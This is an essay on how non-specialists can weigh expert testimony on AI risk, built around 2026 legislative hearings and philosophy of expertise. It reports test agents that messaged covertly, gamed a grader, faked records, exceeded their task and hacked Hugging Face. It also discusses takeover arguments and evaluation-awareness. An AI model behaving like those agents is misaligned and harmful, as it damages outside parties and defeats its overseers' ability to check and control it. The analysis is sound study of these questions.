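# How far non-technical critics and policymakers can assess AI-risk claims

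## Why people who are not specialists must rely on experts

An AI-risk claim is a claim about how likely, severe or preventable some harm from artificial intelligence is. Such claims may be alarming or reassuring. Legislators, journalists, campaigners and ordinary citizens have to decide what to make of them. Nearly all of these people lack the training to settle the question from the technical evidence and will not acquire it before they have to decide, so they must judge whom to believe.

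The New York City Council faced this problem on 5 October 2026, when all 51 members met to consider a package of AI bills. Izaguirre (2026) reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that the bills would make companies disclose information about their AI tools, require third-party approval for AI systems in the city and give whistleblowers a share of fines. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the members that humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could lead to extinction. Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, testified that the companies are bad at noticing when a system is misaligned (when it pursues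 aims its makers did not intend), and that they may think they have solved the problem when they have only patched it.

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the same members that their systems already improve people's lives and that safety is their overriding concern. The Speaker, Julie Menin, asked each company how likely the worst case was. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered "I don't know", and added that a chance of 1%, 10% or 20% would be equally unacceptable. The companies did not flatly deny the danger. The two sides differed over whether the companies can be relied on to contain it, and a vote on third-party approval depends largely on that question. Outside the chamber, President Trump has been blunter, calling fears about AI a "hoax". A lawyer from EPIC, a privacy organisation, pressed the council to deal with harms that AI is already doing to New Yorkers.

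Charles Willard (1990), in *Authority*, argues that public decision-makers cannot escape their dependence on expert testimony by trying to master complex fields themselves, although he concedes that deference closes off debate. John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gives the general reason: no one has time to examine all the relevant evidence, and much of it is accessible only to people with long training. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs.

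Specialists must also rely on other experts for most of their own field. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics article with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, five groups in different places divided up the analysis, and many of the authors could not have explained how the team had reached a given number. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might call for. Professors as well as senators can be laypeople about AI, and AI engineers are laypeople about much of it.

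### What makes someone an expert

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) defines an expert in a field as someone who has far more true beliefs about it than most people, or fewer false ones, and the skill to reach true answers to new questions. He also requires experts to meet a minimum standard, which he admits is vague, because where nearly everyone is badly wrong, a person who avoids a few common errors still knows too little. A person widely believed to be an expert may not be one, so it is more cautious to call a witness before a council a putative expert, meaning someone who claims expertise or whom others credit with it.

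Goldman also separates the primary questions of a field, which its researchers are trying to answer, from its secondary ones. Whether advanced AI will escape human control is a primary question, while what evidence exists so far and what prominent researchers make of it are secondary questions. Someone who knows the whole literature can still be wrong about the primary questions, and Goldman calls such a person an expert only in a weak sense. So when two witnesses hold opposed views across a field's primary questions, at most one of them is an expert in the strong sense, whatever their degrees, though both may still be excellent guides to the state of the evidence.

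Other philosophers object to defining experts by the truth of their beliefs. Hardwig points out that under such a definition, often nobody can say who the experts are, not even the experts themselves. He instead ties the word to sustained and relevant inquiry, which makes error less likely but does not rule it out. Thomas Grundmann, in a chapter also called *Experts*, gives the example of Max, who cannot do advanced mathematics but has a friend, a world-famous mathematician, who correctly answers anything he asks. Max can form any number of true beliefs about mathematics without being a mathematician. Grundmann defines an expert by how much evidence a person has and how well she reasons from it, again with a minimum standard of competence.

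The minimum competence required of an expert matters for AI risk. Grundmann counts Ptolemy as an expert astronomer in his own time, but says that Franz Gall, the phrenologist, was never an expert, because nobody can competently read character from the shape of a skull. A sceptic can ask whether anyone is yet competent to judge the probability of an AI takeover. Long study of the subject doesn't settle this, because if nobody is competent, the people who have studied it longest are better informed than everyone else but still not experts.

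### Claims a layperson cannot check

Goldman calls a statement esoteric when it belongs to the field of expertise and the layperson cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric when she can find out.

Sometimes a council member cannot tell whether a claim is true because she does not understand the words. If a witness had said that an agent's policy generalises poorly under distributional shift, most council members would not have understood. But she may also understand a claim and have no way to check it. Coxon testified that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people "do not check it that carefully anymore". Everyone in the room could understand that, but no council member could verify it. Much of the testimony was like this. Such claims are probably riskier for a lay audience than technical ones, because listeners can easily mistake understanding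 a claim for being able to judge it.

Laypeople have trouble assessing whole arguments as well as single statements. Even if they accept every premise, they will struggle to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, and opposing experts will usually dispute that point.

Whether a statement is esoteric depends on the position of the person judging it, and can change over time. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone on the street in Santa Fe that day will know. Some AI-risk claims have already changed in this way. Whether AI agents could escape a test and attack an outside company was once a question for specialists. Gioino reported that Kokotajlo could point to a case OpenAI had made public, in which its agents escaped an internal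 test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. What the break-in implies about later systems is still esoteric. If the prediction that humanity will lose control of AI came true, ordinary people could tell that too, but too late for a legislature to make use of it.

### Whether trust in experts is blind

In Hardwig's account, an expert, A, has good reasons for believing some proposition p, and a layperson, B, lacks those reasons but has good grounds for thinking that A has them. B has not carried out the inquiry, is not competent to do so, cannot assess A's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig still counts B's belief as rational, since otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational. But he argues that B's reasons for trusting A are not evidence for p, because the case for p is no stronger after B learns that A has the evidence than it was before.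 B can also do little to check on A. Good questions will expose the more obvious quacks, but beyond that B would have to know what A knows, and getting another expert to vouch for A only makes the chain of trust longer. In a 1991 paper, Hardwig first called this kind of trust "at least partially" blind and then, as Goldman notes, simply blind.

Some people accept that non-specialists depend on experts but disagree with this description of that dependence. Ben Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts Hardwig's point that people rely on one another but rejects the thesis that the layperson has no evidence. Klemens Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, proposes how beliefs based on trust can still be justified and count as knowledge.

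Goldman replies that a layperson who lacks the expert's reasons may have other reasons, which he labels R*, for thinking that the expert's reasons are good, or that one expert's are better than another's. Similarly, a juror who did not see a crime can choose between two eyewitnesses' accounts by finding out whether each witness was at the scene and how well each sees. Goldman claims only that laypeople can have such reasons, not that they always do or that the reasons are easy to get.

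When a layperson relies on a single expert, Goldman allows her little that Hardwig's formula did not already allow. The two philosophers differ mainly over what she can do when experts disagree. Hardwig concedes that she then has no method for deciding between them, and must suspend belief or, if she cannot, decide on what he calls a nonrational basis. He allows exceptions where she can rank the experts or has grounds to think that one of them is biased or lying, and Goldman in effect asks how far those exceptions extend. The answer matters in practice to a legislator because, even if she suspends belief, abstaining or postponing the vote still has an effect, since it leaves the existing law in force.

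### When two experts conflict

Some philosophers hold that nobody needs special reasons to believe what others tell them. Tyler Burge argues that a person may accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons against it, and that this entitlement does not rest on experience. Richard Foley similarly thinks it reasonable to let others influence us even when we know nothing about their reliability. Goldman does not try to refute them, but he observes that what we learn about a speaker can change how much we should trust what they say. In his examples, a sophisticated mathematical proposition deserves more credence when it comes from a mathematics professor than from a nine-year-old, and a man calling out the colours of passing cars loses his credibility once we see that he is wearing a blindfold.

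The default right to believe an expert does not help when two experts contradict each other. A council member may start with a right to believe Coxon and an equal right to believe a company scientist who thinks control is achievable. She can see that their claims conflict, so she cannot have the right, all things considered, to believe both. Only something she learns about the speakers, or about what other people think, can give her a reason to believe one over the other.

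Goldman's novice/two-expert problem is whether a person who remains a novice can justifiably treat one putative expert as more credible than another. Scientists have an easier time judging their colleagues because they can start from their own opinions on the subject, whereas the novice has none, or none that she trusts. Iskra Fileva argues in *What Do Experts Know?* that when qualified people disagree, a layperson should assume that each of them has at best expert opinion rather than knowledge. One of them may know, but the layperson cannot tell which. By that standard, she should treat both "more likely than not" and the assurance that the companies can manage as opinions worth hearing.

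### What deference asks of a layperson

To defer is to believe something because an expert says so, without having judged the evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether the layperson should then set aside her own reasons. Linda Zagzebski and Arnon Keren hold that the expert's view replaces them. Grundmann likewise says that to treat someone as an authority is to accept her judgements in the field, regardless of any other reasons one has on the point. Jennifer Lackey, whose position Grundmann reports, thinks of experts as advisers whose word is evidence, often very strong evidence, that the layperson weighs with her other reasons.

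Suppose a council member has a hunch that people will always be able to switch a machine off. On the replacement account, she should set the hunch aside once she has recognised a witness as an expert on the question, because her judgement is less reliable than the witness's and mixing it in can only make the result worse. On Lackey's account, she should weigh the hunch against the testimony, though good testimony would usually outweigh it. Weighing has the advantage of giving her grounds to doubt an expert who says something absurd. But a layperson may also find an expert's claim absurd merely because it is unfamiliar, and in that case the replacement account is better.

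Neither account includes a way to choose which witness to start with. If she lets Coxon's view replace her own reasons about AI and then hears an equally qualified witness say the opposite, she can choose between them only by using what she knows about the two witnesses. Even the strictest version of deference has to allow her to use that knowledge, since she needed it to recognise an expert in the first place.

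### Five tests, and the people who must apply them

Goldman lists five sources of evidence for choosing between rival experts, without claiming that the list is complete:

1. A layperson can consider the arguments that the rivals give for their own views and against each other's.
2. She can ask how many other putative experts agree with each of them.
3. She can look at how people competent to judge expertise rate the two, including the degrees and posts they have earned.
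4. She can look for interests and biases that might distort what either of them says.
5. She can check how often each has been right in the past.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best of these tests, but he notes that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look one up. Among later writers, Elizabeth Anderson thinks ordinary citizens can apply such tests with little trouble, while Neil Levy doubts that people without expertise can apply them well.

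Among laypeople, a policymaker has the best access to experts but very little time. The New York council subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Turner, a power it seldom uses. Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Sanders had arranged a one-hour private briefing in the US Senate for 16 September 2026 with the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra. A policymaker's decision binds other people, and she answers for it to voters.

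Public critics, such as journalists, campaigners or professors of other subjects, can spend months on a single question. They cannot compel anyone to testify, so they depend on what AI companies publish and on people who are willing to talk. They are responsible for what they lead their readers to believe, and if they find the evidence unclear, they can say so without reaching a conclusion.

Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by a lottery designed to reflect the population. They hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. They may have several days with the subject and can question specialists face to face, but the organisers generally choose those specialists beforehand. Goldman's juror also hears experts whom others have chosen, but a jury's verdict takes effect, while a government can usually decline an assembly's recommendations.

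## Which parts of an AI-risk claim a layperson can check

An AI-risk claim is usually several claims put together, and a layperson can check some of them much better than others. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, printed a five-minute talk that he had given to a US Senate subcommittee five days before he testified in New York. It contained claims of six kinds:

- A reported event: AI agents attacked Hugging Face although they knew that this was outside their assigned tasks.
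- A test result: the same agents had apparently scored reasonably well on tests of alignment.
- A claim about how AI systems work: they increasingly understand when someone is evaluating them.
- A forecast: there is about a 50% chance that AI companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028.
- A conceptual premise: it makes sense to speak of AI systems as having goals, and of a "superintelligence" that is better than the best humans at everything.
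- A judgement of value and policy: AI companies should cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research from about half to, for example, 10%.

A senator who believes Kokotajlo about the attack may then accept the forecast and the proposed cut too, but the evidence for the attack does little to support either, and each kind of claim has to be checked differently.

| Kind of claim | What a layperson can check alone | What she can check with help | What she must trust |
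|---|---|---|---|
| Reported event | Whether the people involved agree about it, including those it embarrasses | Whether documents support the details | That the records are complete |
| Test result | The definition, the score and the trend | Whether the statistics hold up when someone else redoes them | That the test tells us about anything outside it |
| How systems work | Whether the speaker is consistent | Whether outside researchers have found the same thing | Nearly everything else |
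| Forecast | Whether it has a date and an outcome that anyone could recognise | The assumptions behind it and the forecaster's record | The probability |
| Conceptual premise | Whether a word keeps the same meaning throughout the argument | What objections philosophers have raised | Very little |
| Value and policy | Whether she accepts the aim and the sacrifice | What the measure would do and cost | Predictions of its effects |

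Claims about how systems work are the hardest for a layperson to check, even when someone shows her the evidence. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, told senators about an OpenAI model whose written reasoning was no longer entirely in English. A senator could look at a sample and confirm that she could not read it, but she could not tell whether a specialist could read it or whether it concealed anything.

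Companies also keep much of the evidence to themselves. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as in the past, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) omits, at Anthropic's request, most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An outside review is better than the company's word alone, but readers have to trust METR because they cannot follow its reasoning. The same problem affects claims that rely on METR's estimate. Less than six weeks after Kokotajlo's talk, he and his colleagues brought their forecast for automated AI research forward to 2027, citing that estimate (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*,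 2026). Readers can see that the forecast changed and why, but they cannot check whether the withheld evidence justifies the change.

Laypeople can judge conceptual premises better than they may think. When a witness says that an AI system "wants" something, a council member can ask whether the argument would still work if the system only behaved as if it wanted it. An argument about damage to other people's computers would still work, but one about whether the system deserves blame probably wouldn't. Answering this question takes some patience but no knowledge of machine learning.

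### A test result: METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is a widely quoted measure of how quickly AI is improving. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long successful attempts take. It then gives an AI system several attempts at each task. The AI system is less likely to succeed at tasks that take humans longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

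A layperson who knows what a time horizon measures can catch some common mistakes. A two-hour horizon means that an AI system is expected to succeed on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. It does not mean that the system can work alone for two hours, since the system is usually several times faster than a person. Nor does it mean that the system has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and got mixed results on the rest.

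A layperson can also follow the trend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's original chart doubled every four months, or grew eightfold in a year. METR updated the chart in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

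To know how reliable these numbers are, she needs help from people who can redo the statistics. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the way METR handles uncertainty about the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's human times are systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, a horizon of ten hours could really be about four hours or 23. So the claim that AI is improving fast on these tasks is more reliable than any particular number of hours.

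Equal steps on METR's chart may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A layperson would be unlikely to suspect this from the chart.

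The most important question is whether the tasks represent real work, and a layperson has to rely on experts who disagree about it. METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, since they come with full instructions and a program can usually score the result. It compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, and an experienced employee would often be faster. METR has also found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's measure, at 80% reliability, are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its own internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He had to estimate the METR figures from a different index of AI ability, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the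 choice of index alone would be hard put to explain so large a gap.

METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, partly to address this problem. According to Newsroom America, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A council member who hears that AI can do tasks of a certain length can reasonably ask which tasks were used and who marked them. She will understand the answer, but specialists still need to judge how much it should lower her estimate of what AI can do in an office or a laboratory.

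### The Hugging Face incident

People have cited the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to support claims about what AI systems did, why they did it, what later systems will do and what the law should be. The evidence for these claims differs greatly.

OpenAI was testing whether AI agents could exploit known weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks were impossible to complete in the required way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat on the test. Some of them found Hugging Face login details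 exposed on the internet, and on 11 July agents got into the company's servers and then its private data. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Most of them stopped running early on 12 July, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

A layperson has good reason to believe the main facts of the incident, because OpenAI, which had a strong incentive to play it down, and Hugging Face, the victim, have both published accounts of it. She has weaker grounds for trusting the details. The investigators relied on data from OpenAI, and there was so much that they left most of the reading to an OpenAI model, which made mistakes and once missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart. An attentive reader can also find a discrepancy herself. Liu reported that METR's president told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, but the figure in METR's own report is tens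 of thousands. She can't tell which is right, though the difference matters little.

METR inferred that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored, and less to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a way to produce the correct answers. But they believed that a grader would read the records of their work and reject any answer they had got in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool the grader. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers. Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the others.

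A reader can follow this inference as a juror follows an argument about motive, but she sees only a small part of the evidence. METR had about 1,300 full transcripts, but OpenAI allowed it to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, and the reader has to trust METR that these are typical. METR had to rely on a model that tended to favor the agent whose transcript it was reading, and it could not rule out that the model had misled it. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, although the ones METR found were all small and obvious tests.

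METR could not examine another possible explanation. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in some situations, which may be why they followed one another's requests so readily. If so, OpenAI might be able to prevent a repeat by changing that training. If the main cause is instead a willingness to do anything for a passing mark, the problem is likely to turn up in many other places.

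**What it implies about later systems.** Kokotajlo told the senators that if the same thing happens in a year or two with much more capable systems, people may not notice until it is too late. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last, and said this was a personal opinion. The investigation did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. Predicting what later systems will do requires answers to at least some of those questions.

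Some facts make the alarming prediction more plausible. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, and that they went on to break into more of its own systems after 13 July. Others make it less plausible. Impossible tasks pushed the agents towards cheating, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its public model from hacking. METR thought those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. A layperson can tell whether each fact supports the prediction, but lacks the knowledge to judge how much weight to give it.

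**What the law should be.** Senator Josh Hawley proposed that AI companies pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, noted that criminal law usually requires proof of intent, which is awkward when a machine has acted by itself. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. A senator who thinks that whoever creates a danger should pay for it can support either idea without having an opinion about superintelligence. Kokotajlo's proposal to cut the computing power used for AI research, by contrast, would be expensive and makes sense mainly if his forecast is roughly right.

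Even the policy question involves factual claims, some of which fall outside AI researchers' expertise. Senator Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let AI agents operate unchecked. People who study the Chinese government can help assess that disagreement, but machine-learning researchers have little more expertise on it than the senators do.

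### Why experts do not decide how much risk is acceptable

An AI researcher may know much better than a council member how likely an accident is. But her training doesn't make her a better judge of how much risk New Yorkers should accept in return for cheaper services or better medicine, because that isn't a question about AI. When Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI told the council that a 1% chance of disaster would be as unacceptable as a 20% chance, her technical knowledge gave her no extra authority on what is acceptable.

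The people who would bear a risk have a claim to be asked about it, whether or not they reason well. So even if moral philosophers know the arguments about values better than most people, that may be a good reason to listen to them, but it doesn't give them the right to decide. Elizabeth Anderson argues that technical policies can be democratically legitimate as long as citizens can judge reliably which experts to trust. On that view, citizens can leave the science to others and still choose the policy's goals.

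In *Science, Values, and Citizens*, Heather Douglas argues that laypeople can also criticise the science itself. Few of them understand the evidence well enough to dispute it, but where scientists' social and ethical values affect their work, a citizen with different values can legitimately object. She can also object to how the science is done. Douglas argues that science is reliable partly because researchers publish their results and have to answer criticism. By that standard, a citizen can complain that evidence is missing from METR's report on Anthropic without knowing what it was. Anthropic defended the omission by saying that the material could help other developers move faster. She may well think that a serious danger, so she has to weigh it against openness, a judgement that technical training can't make for her.

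### When a dispute about probability changes the decision

A legislator who cannot settle how likely a disaster is may not need to. Let p be the probability of the harm, L the loss if it happens, r the share of the risk that a precaution would remove, and C what the precaution costs. Without the precaution, the expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) is p × L. With it, the probability falls to p × (1 − r), so the expected loss is p × (1 − r) × L, and the cost C comes on top. The precaution is the cheaper choice if

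p × (1 − r) × L + C < p × L

which simplifies to

p × r × L > C.

Dividing both sides by r × L gives a break-even probability, C / (r × L). The precaution is worth its cost only if p is higher than that. Two experts' disagreement about p therefore matters to the legislator's vote only if the break-even probability lies between their estimates.

In an invented example, a disaster would cost $500 billion, and an approval scheme for AI systems would remove a tenth of the risk. One expert puts the probability of the disaster at 5% and another at 30%. The first should expect the scheme to prevent $2.5 billion of losses, and the second $15 billion. Judged by expected losses alone, their disagreement affects whether the scheme is worthwhile only if it costs between $2.5 billion and $15 billion.

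| Cost of the scheme | Break-even probability | Expert who says 5% | Expert who says 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2% | Adopt it | Adopt it |
| $5 billion | 10% | Reject it | Adopt it |
| $20 billion | 40% | Reject it | Reject it |

The legislator can vote for the scheme if it costs $1 billion, or against it if it costs $20 billion, without deciding which expert is right. She has to choose between them only in the middle case. Dwyer's remark can be read in the same way. Whether the probability is 1%, 10% or 20% doesn't affect the decision on a cheap measure with a break-even point below 1%, but it does determine whether a measure that breaks even at 8% is worthwhile.

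The share of the risk removed, r, matters as much as p, since halving either one halves the benefit, but it tends to get less attention. Even a council certain that a disaster was coming would have no reason to pass a bill that did nothing to prevent it. The New York dispute over whether the companies can be relied on was largely a disagreement about r, in this case how much outside approval would add.

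The rule works less well for human extinction. If L is large enough, even a tiny p makes the left-hand side bigger than any cost, so the rule would seem to justify almost any measure that somebody says might help. But a precaution can also increase the risk. If strict American regulation let less careful developers elsewhere reach advanced AI first, as some senators feared, r could be negative and the measure would be harmful even if it cost nothing. The legislator should therefore worry less about the exact value of p and more about whether the measure would reduce the danger at all. She also has to decide questions that the rule leaves open, such as whether to accept a somewhat higher average loss to avoid the very worst outcome, and whether it matters that the people who pay for a precaution are not the people it protects.

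### Whether facts and values can be kept apart

This assumes that experts can supply p and r while the public supplies the values. Many philosophers of science think that the two are already mixed together in the numbers the public sees. Schroeder's *Democratic Values* gives the example of a large 1996 study of the global burden of disease, whose main result was that psychiatric conditions made up 10.5% of the total. The study counted ill health in middle life more heavily than in infancy or old age, and future ill health less than present. Without those two choices, the figure falls to 5.6%. Schroeder thinks the choices were defensible, but they were value judgements, and other reasonable people could have made different ones.

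In the Hugging Face investigation, METR reported that at least 20% of the agents in its data had shown a clear interest in tampering with the records of their work. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and counted some other forms of tampering, came to about 50%. How much an agent must do to count as "interested in tampering" depends partly on whether one worries more about missing a danger or raising a false alarm, which is a question of values.

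Schroeder thinks that the usual recommendation, that scientists be open about such choices, often won't help. The disease study involved more than ten value choices that noticeably affected its results, and no layperson could work out how they combined, so disclosure mostly gives her a reason for distrust. He proposes that when scientists have to rely on values, they use those of the public or its representatives. He admits that this is imperfect. It would be harder to apply to AI, where private companies do much of the measuring and have no duty to use anyone's values except their own.

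A value judgement hidden in an estimate affects a decision only if it moves the estimate past the break-even probability. A health minister who would fund psychiatric care if it accounted for more than 3% of the burden of disease could ignore the difference between 10.5% and 5.6%, but that difference would change her decision if her threshold were 8%. A legislator can ask an expert to redo the calculation with different definitions or weights and say whether the result crosses the threshold. She can understand the answer without following the calculation, but she has to ask for it. The researchers who led the disease study had tested how much their two choices mattered, but according to Schroeder they never qualified their headline claim.

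## Judging arguments, and judging experts by how they argue

A legislator or journalist listening to experts argue about AI risk can use their arguments in two ways, which Goldman calls direct and indirect justification. Her justification is direct when she has good reason to accept the premises, sees that they strongly support the conclusion, and believes it on that basis. It is indirect when she cannot judge the premises but infers from how the experts argue that one of them knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

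Suppose a witness tells a council that outside approval of AI systems will fail because inspectors will depend on the companies for information. A council member who has dealt with building inspectors may know enough to agree. Another may be unable to tell whether the claim is true, but may notice that an opposing witness answers it with evidence and that the first witness has no reply.

### An argument that AI will take control

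AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has published ten arguments that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. One of them goes roughly as follows:

1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own.
2. People will not work out how to give these systems goals that are compatible with human welfare and values.
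3. The systems will be highly competent, because people will build or select them to be, and so they will gain the power to achieve their goals.
4. Therefore AI systems will mostly control the future, and will direct it against human welfare or values.

A layperson can largely accept the premise that people will build such systems, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were already working without a person directing each step. The premise about compatible goals is almost entirely technical, because it depends on how training shapes a system and whether better methods are coming. The premise about power combines a technical forecast of competence with a claim about society, that competence brings power. Programmers have no special knowledge of the social claim. AI Impacts lists two objections to it that a layperson could have thought of: power takes many forms, and the argument seems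 to apply equally to corporations, which have not taken over the world.

A careful reader may also notice a gap in the argument, since a system could have goals that differ from ours without trying to take power from us. Defenders of the argument usually fill this gap with the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals will all seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that power being useful to an agent does not mean the agent will pursue it, let alone pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument works only if AI systems care so little about such things that they would accept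 the disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power.

Readers can follow that objection without knowing any machine learning, but they need some knowledge of how training goes wrong to decide whether AI systems will be so indifferent. Thorstad discusses an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, then started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He points out that many such examples involve very simple systems, and argues that language models understand morality much better. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

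A layperson could easily accept this reply without asking whether a model's answer to such a question predicts what it will do. The month after Thorstad's paper appeared, many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. The attack was far less serious than disempowering humanity, so it doesn't refute Thorstad, but it makes the refusal weaker evidence. A layperson would also have to take on trust Thorstad's criticism of several mathematical theorems about power-seeking, most of which build on work by Alex Turner (who testified in New York) and his colleagues.

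Even a reader who finds every premise plausible cannot conclude much. AI Impacts notes that whether this type of argument succeeds is a quantitative question. Thorstad sets out a longer version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who makes each of his six premises conditional on the ones before, so a reader can multiply her probabilities for the six. If she gives each premise 90%, the conclusion has a probability of about 53%. At 70% each it is about 12%, and at 50% each, less than 2%. Many people would call a claim "plausible" at 50%, 70% or 90%, and a layperson has little basis for choosing between 70% and 90% on a technical premise.

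### An argument that the warnings are a distraction

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct an argument that critics of these warnings often make in the press. It begins with the premise that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing that they should regulate themselves.
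- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders aim their bills at future AI.

The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today. The conclusion is that it does distract from them.

None of this requires knowledge of machine learning, and a layperson can look up much of the evidence. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which counts against the claim about political leaders. Causation is harder to establish. Swoboda and colleagues think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry more about existential risk. They also doubt that attention to one danger always takes attention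 away from another, although they concede some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the evidence mostly does not support the argument. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. A reader who has looked up the California bills herself has less reason to worry about this affiliation, because she doesn't have to take their word for what the bills show, but she may still wonder whether it influenced their choice of examples. She would also need newer examples, since these date from 2024. At the New York hearing in 2026, the council heard about both extinction and present harms.

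A layperson can work out without help that the argument, even if sound, does not show that the existential risk is small. Talk about a danger can distract people from other dangers even when that danger is real.

### What a careful reader may still be missing

Some people who discuss AI risk on internet forums think any careful reader can judge much of the dispute for herself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, criticises what he calls "modest epistemology", the habit of deferring to the majority, the academic mainstream or recognised elites even when one has specific reasons to think they are wrong. He thinks, for example, that an outsider could reasonably judge the Bank of Japan's monetary policy to be mistaken. On this view, a reader who spots a bad inference in an argument about AI should not drop her objection just because a famous researcher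 made the argument.

Critics on the same forums reply that this view requires both that experts are often wrong in ways an outsider can see and that the outsider can reliably identify those cases. The second claim is harder to defend. Yudkowsky himself warns in *Living in an Inadequate World* that a sloppy thinker will always find some reason to dismiss the experts, even physicists on the Higgs boson. He adds that people usually notice failings in systems like American health care by reading economists who blog about them. Those readers still rely on experts and have to choose which ones to read.

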